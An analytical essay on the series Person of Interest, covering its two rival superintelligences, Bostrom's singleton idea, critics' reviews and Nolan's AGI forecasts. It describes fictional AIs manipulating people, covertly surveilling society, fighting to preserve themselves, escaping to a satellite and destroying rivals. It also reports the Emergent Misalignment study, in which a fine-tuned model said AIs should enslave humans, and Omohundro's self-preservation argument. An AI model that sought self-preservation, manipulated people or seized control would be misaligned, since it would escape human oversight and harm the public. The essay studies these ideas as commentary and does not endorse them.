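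Real developers in 2026 publish the values they intend for their models. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a Model Spec. Anyone can read and criticize these documents, as Collier could not with the Machine, but the companies still decide what goes into them. Training can also produce values the developer didn't intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. None of the examples mentioned how AIs should treat people, but afterwards the model sometimes replied to unrelated questions by saying that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

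## One superintelligence or several, and how critics judged the portrayal

The values of a superintelligence matter most if it has no rivals, but Greer expects rivals. In the finale he tells Finch that one day "a pantheon of super-intelligent beings will watch over us" and use human agents to meddle in our affairs. According to The A.V. Club's *Person of Interest* review, he then notices how sickened Finch looks and adds drily that someone has to be in charge.

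### Nolan's case for several AIs

Nolan thinks real AI will probably develop this way too. He told Gizmodo in May 2014 that much speculative fiction assumes all intelligence will eventually merge into one. He thinks this doesn't match how life developed, because new forms of life seldom converge. His example was the explosion of competing life forms in the Cretaceous period, though he probably meant the much earlier Cambrian. He compared computer viruses and worms to single-celled organisms and said they will at some point combine, by design or by accident, into something organized enough for us to recognize as AI. After that he expects a period, either short or very long, in which several such intelligences compete and use people against each other.

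The analogy is weaker than it looks because a bacterium can't foresee that a new species will compete with it, let alone plan to stop that species from evolving, whereas a superintelligence might do both. Biology also offers some support for the idea of a single superintelligence. All known life descends from a common ancestor, so if life started more than once, only one line seems to have lasted.

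The writers made one AI moral and the other morally dubious, partly for dramatic reasons. Plageman told Gizmodo that it was fun to watch the dubious one use its power with few qualms about free will. Nolan liked the idea of a "private war" in which each AI manipulates a small team of loyal humans.

### Why the first superintelligence might be the only one

Nolan also saw the main objection to his own view. When Gizmodo asked in early 2015 whether Samaritan could prevent other AIs from being built, he said it might be very interested in "strangling its rivals in the cradle", or in cultivating them.

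If an AI eliminated its rivals, the result could be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton.

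Bostrom describes how a singleton might form. A group could make a breakthrough in AI that puts it decisively ahead, then use its lead to stop everyone else from catching up. With good enough surveillance, the singleton could detect every challenge from within and might last forever. Bostrom also points to a long historical trend towards larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international institutions. He thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton, though he considers the question open.

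Much of this resembles Greer's plan. Samaritan is a surveillance system with a standing order to eliminate threats to its own survival. Bostrom adds that a catastrophe could speed up the formation of a singleton, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Greer uses a bombing to get Samaritan the government feeds. Greer also hopes for a more just rule, and Bostrom similarly says that a good singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that competing powers can't. But if a singleton turns out badly, so does the whole civilization, because nobody can emigrate and no better-run rival exists to overtake it.

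The two views are partly compatible. A singleton can contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a democratic state does, so Greer's pantheon could exist with one member in charge of the rest. The views differ on whether any one AI will be able to stop the others.

### The hidden war in season 4

The two AIs meet halfway through season 4, in "The Cold War". Samaritan first shows its power by giving New York a day without crime and then a day of chaos and bloodshed. Root then speaks for the Machine and a child speaks for Samaritan. Gizmodo's *The Most Terrible Revelation In Last Night's Person Of Interest* describes their argument. The Machine wants to preserve free will and believes the world should belong to humanity. Samaritan thinks free will is an excuse for ideology, which leads to killing. It doesn't want to wipe people out, because both AIs need the information that humans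 generate.

Samaritan asks whether the Machine knows it can't win, and the Machine says yes but intends to fight anyway. Samaritan rejects the chance to live alongside another superintelligence and wants the Machine destroyed. They reach an impasse, and Samaritan starts to crash the world economy. By the end of the season it has nearly destroyed the Machine, and what remains fits in a briefcase. Nolan told TVLine that this remnant was like a strand of DNA that the team would have to grow back into the Machine.

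This is good evidence that Samaritan would suppress its rivals, but being ahead isn't enough to make it a singleton. It has the government feeds and far more resources, yet it still takes a year to find a competitor that hid before Samaritan was switched on.

Few people notice any of this. *This Is the Next World*, a PopMatters essay by the critic Abigail Nussbaum, lists what Samaritan does in the meantime: it plants surveillance software in schoolchildren's computers, buys and sells newspapers to get rid of troublesome journalists, and reorganizes a small town's government to hide a factory that makes brain implants. Some minor characters sense that something is wrong, but most people carry on, perhaps a little happier than before. Bostrom had suggested that a superintelligent singleton could be almost undetectable in daily life. Nolan told Gizmodo that people might miss it because they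 no longer attribute the weather to gods, and so would be unlikely to believe that an invisible hand was manipulating markets and politics.

Greer's position is odd because he predicted a pantheon of AIs but serves Samaritan, which spends two seasons trying to destroy the only other member, the Machine.

### The world without the Machine

By ".exe", the second-to-last episode, Finch has a computer virus called ICE-9 that can destroy Samaritan but would also destroy the Machine. As he prepares the virus, the Machine shows him simulations of a world in which he never built it.

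Some people are better off in this world. Ingram and Carter are alive, and Finch was never injured, although he never met Grace and feels lost. Others are worse off. Reese came home in time to save Jessica, the woman he loved, but she left him because of his past, and he killed himself a few months later. Shaw still kills people for the government. In a review for Doux Reviews, sunbunny (2016) quotes Finch's verdict that this world wasn't "definitively better or worse" than the real one, just different, to which the Machine replies, "Are you sure, Harold?"

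It then shows him that somebody would have built Samaritan anyway, and that nothing would have stopped it. In The A.V. Club's *The exec producers of Person Of Interest suspect Facebook will destroy the world* (2016), Plageman said the episode shows what the world would look like "if there was only Samaritan".

The simulation fits what viewers already know. The government closed Samaritan in 2005 because the Machine worked, and would have had little reason to close it otherwise. The Machine is not a neutral source, since it wants to persuade Finch to release the virus, but it is arguing for its own destruction, so its motive is hard to call selfish. It also knows the virus's password and could imitate Finch's voice to activate it, but it leaves the choice to him.

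Finch releases the virus. The simulation gives him a reason to value a second superintelligence as a check on the first, but the real contest between the two AIs has killed Root and damaged the world economy.

### How the series settles it

In the series finale, "return 0", Samaritan has kept a copy of itself in a Federal Reserve vault, out of the virus's reach. Finch and Reese infect that copy too, but it tries to escape to a Russian satellite. Reese goes to the roof it is transmitting from and sends a copy of the Machine after it. Samaritan fires a missile at the building, killing Reese. The Machine's copy destroys Samaritan's on the satellite, then returns to Earth a week later and calls Shaw on a payphone.

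So the series ends with one superintelligence, which survived by destroying the other. This ending is closer to Nolan's remark about the cradle than to Greer's pantheon. The Machine has no rivals left, but it still isn't a singleton in Bostrom's sense because it doesn't try to run anything. PopMatters says the Machine accepts that human life is messy, whereas Samaritan wanted to put it in order.

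The ending doesn't show what the Machine would do about the next superintelligence. Earlier in season 5, Finch made miniature versions of both AIs and had them fight inside a laptop shielded by a Faraday cage, which blocks signals. After ".exe", Telltale TV noted that the miniature versions were still in the team's subway hideout and wondered whether they would matter in the finale, but apparently they don't.

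PopMatters called the conclusion "more than a little pat" because it seems meant to undo the release of superintelligence. The complaint is fair, since the story had insisted that nobody could undo it. The short final season may partly explain the neat ending. CBS ordered 13 episodes instead of the usual 22 or 23, and Plageman told The A.V. Club that there was "definitely more story we could have told". According to TVLine's June 2026 article on *Person of Interest*, the ratings were strong throughout, but CBS wasn't making enough money from the series because of who owned it.

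### Ratings and reviews of "Deus Ex Machina"

About 10.95 million people watched the season 3 finale the night it aired, 4% more than the week before. Recordings watched within seven days brought the total to 14.63 million. The episode won its time slot, though two other CBS dramas drew more viewers that evening.

Matt Fowler of IGN gave the episode 9.5 out of 10. He liked the trial partly because it distracted him from Root's mission, so Samaritan's return as the main threat surprised him. He also thought the ending made "Death Benefit" more important in retrospect, since it showed that the heroes had sealed their fate by sparing the congressman.

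Phil Dyess-Nugent of The A.V. Club gave the episode an A, mainly because its worst people act on ideals they take seriously. Dyess-Nugent also admired the treatment of Finch, who is closer to being right than anyone else in the courtroom but sounds the least sure of it. When Collier calls the Machine a weapon, Finch says he would call it "the best I could do".

io9 interpreted the launch as a picture of "techno-fascism", because Samaritan treats deviance as a crime and so judges people for stepping outside social norms as well as for breaking the law. This is a good description of the launch scene, but it fits the later "correction" less well.

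Peter Watts gave the AI some of its strongest praise in his 2015 essay *Person of Interest*, calling the series perhaps the most consistently well-thought-out exploration of artificial intelligence he had ever seen. He had given up on it after a month in 2011, when the Machine seemed to be a "fortune-cookie dispenser" that supplied a weekly clue. The series later won him over because its writers don't assume an intelligent machine must resemble a human. The Machine doesn't start wondering about love when it wakes up, and it outwits its enemies with tricks such as forged delivery orders. He also liked details that nobody in the story comments on, such as the icons on its screen that change colour as it learns something from an overheard conversation. But he complained about clumsy exposition and the victim-of-the-week format. Watts was writing before the end of season 4, so his praise doesn't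 cover the conclusion that disappointed PopMatters.

### Whether the series teaches helplessness

Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez (2016), in *The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction*, criticize the series using the work of the sociologist Frank Furedi, who argues that Western culture since September 11 treats disaster as inevitable and ordinary people as too weak to prevent it. They find both ideas in the first four seasons. Anyone whose number comes up can turn out to be a killer. Most of the numbers belong to frightened people who need rescuing. By their count, season 3 has 20 victims and one perpetrator. The heroes never consider political action. Vigilance looks like real resistance at first, but Decima turns out to be using it for its own scheme. They conclude that the series hints at a critique of American government but ends up reinforcing fear and discouraging resistance.

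The "Deus Ex Machina" finale gives these critics plenty of evidence. The supposedly public trial has no public audience, and Root says the plan was never about winning. PopMatters makes a related complaint, that the series never questions whether terrorism is an immediate, daily threat. Finch takes that threat for granted in his testimony, which makes it harder to criticize the surveillance.

Root's closing message, that hope is left in Pandora's box, doesn't answer this objection by itself. She addresses it to Finch, and the hope depends on seven people in hiding, most of whom have rare skills. The public doesn't know there is anything to resist. But three of the seven are hackers from earlier cases, so some of the people the team helped do go on to act for themselves.

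The claim about inevitability is weaker. Samaritan comes online because of choices, including the team's decision to spare McCourt. Doux Reviews (2014) blames that decision for dozens of deaths, asks whether it was still right, and credits the series with leaving viewers to decide. The question would make little sense if nobody could have prevented the disaster. Season 5, which the study doesn't cover, also ends with the defeat of an AI that the Machine had admitted it couldn't beat. The A.V. Club's review of "return 0" quotes the series' parting thought that you may never really die "if you help someone, or love someone", which anyone can do, even though it wouldn't have stopped Samaritan.

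### Contact with AI researchers

The finale drew some attention from people who worried about real AI. That week a thread on LessWrong, a forum whose members had long discussed the subject, quoted Nolan telling BuzzFeed that private companies were in an arms race to build AGI. One commenter was impressed that he took AGI seriously, but complained that the show's makers were still talking about privacy and data mining rather than what might happen if AI could replace humans in research and industry. The complaint was reasonable, since Samaritan depends on human agents to the end. Another commenter asked why an AI that can predict a murder can't tell the killer from the victim. Someone replied that it can, but that Finch had left himself only a tiny back door.

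The AI researcher Steve Omohundro discussed the future of AI with Nolan and Plageman for the season 3 DVD. Omohundro is known for arguing that an AI with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. In a short post about the recording, *Person of Interest DVD* (2014), he praised how the series explores the ethics of privacy, security and AI. He singled out its interest in what happens when intelligent systems develop agency and come into conflict.

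Nolan had also talked to people building AI, including Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, according to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025). He credits them and his writers for the technical details that now look prescient. In one episode, the Machine's allies fight to seize game consoles for their graphics chips, and Decima's theft of generators anticipated AI's demand for electricity. Nolan denies having a gift for prophecy and says the pieces were there for anyone who cared to look.

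### Nolan's forecast and the series in 2026

In May 2014 Nolan told Gizmodo that AGI, or "some roughly human-like form of intelligence", would emerge in the next five to ten years, perhaps before the series ended. He told BuzzFeed he was "pretty confident" of seeing AGI within ten years.

AGI had not arrived when the series ended in 2016, or when the ten years ran out in May 2024. The best models then could hold a conversation and write short programs but fell well short of the full range of human cognitive abilities, so Nolan was too early about AGI. His looser phrase is harder to call wrong. Semafor wrote in May 2025 that the ten-year forecast "now seems about right", which is generous but not absurd. As of December 2026, AI can do many kinds of expert work, and researchers still disagree about how far away AGI is. Nolan has so far been right that there would be several AIs. A number of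 companies have models of similar ability, and none is far enough ahead to shut the others down.

The series reached its fifteenth anniversary in September 2026. *15 Years Ago Today* (Motamayor, 2026) called it one of the best science fiction shows of the 2010s and praised its "prescient thoughts on AI". *Person of Interest (Vigilados), una gran serie sobre la vigilancia sin límites* (Wicho, 2026), a Spanish technology blog post, said that its moral questions had become more relevant since the premiere. Wicho had lost track of the series when it was first shown in Spain and watched all of it on Netflix in the summer of 2026. Two admirers don't prove that the series has a large new audience, but Nolan, who has since made *Westworld* and *Fallout*, told Semafor that people talk to him about *Person of Interest* more than almost anything else he has done.
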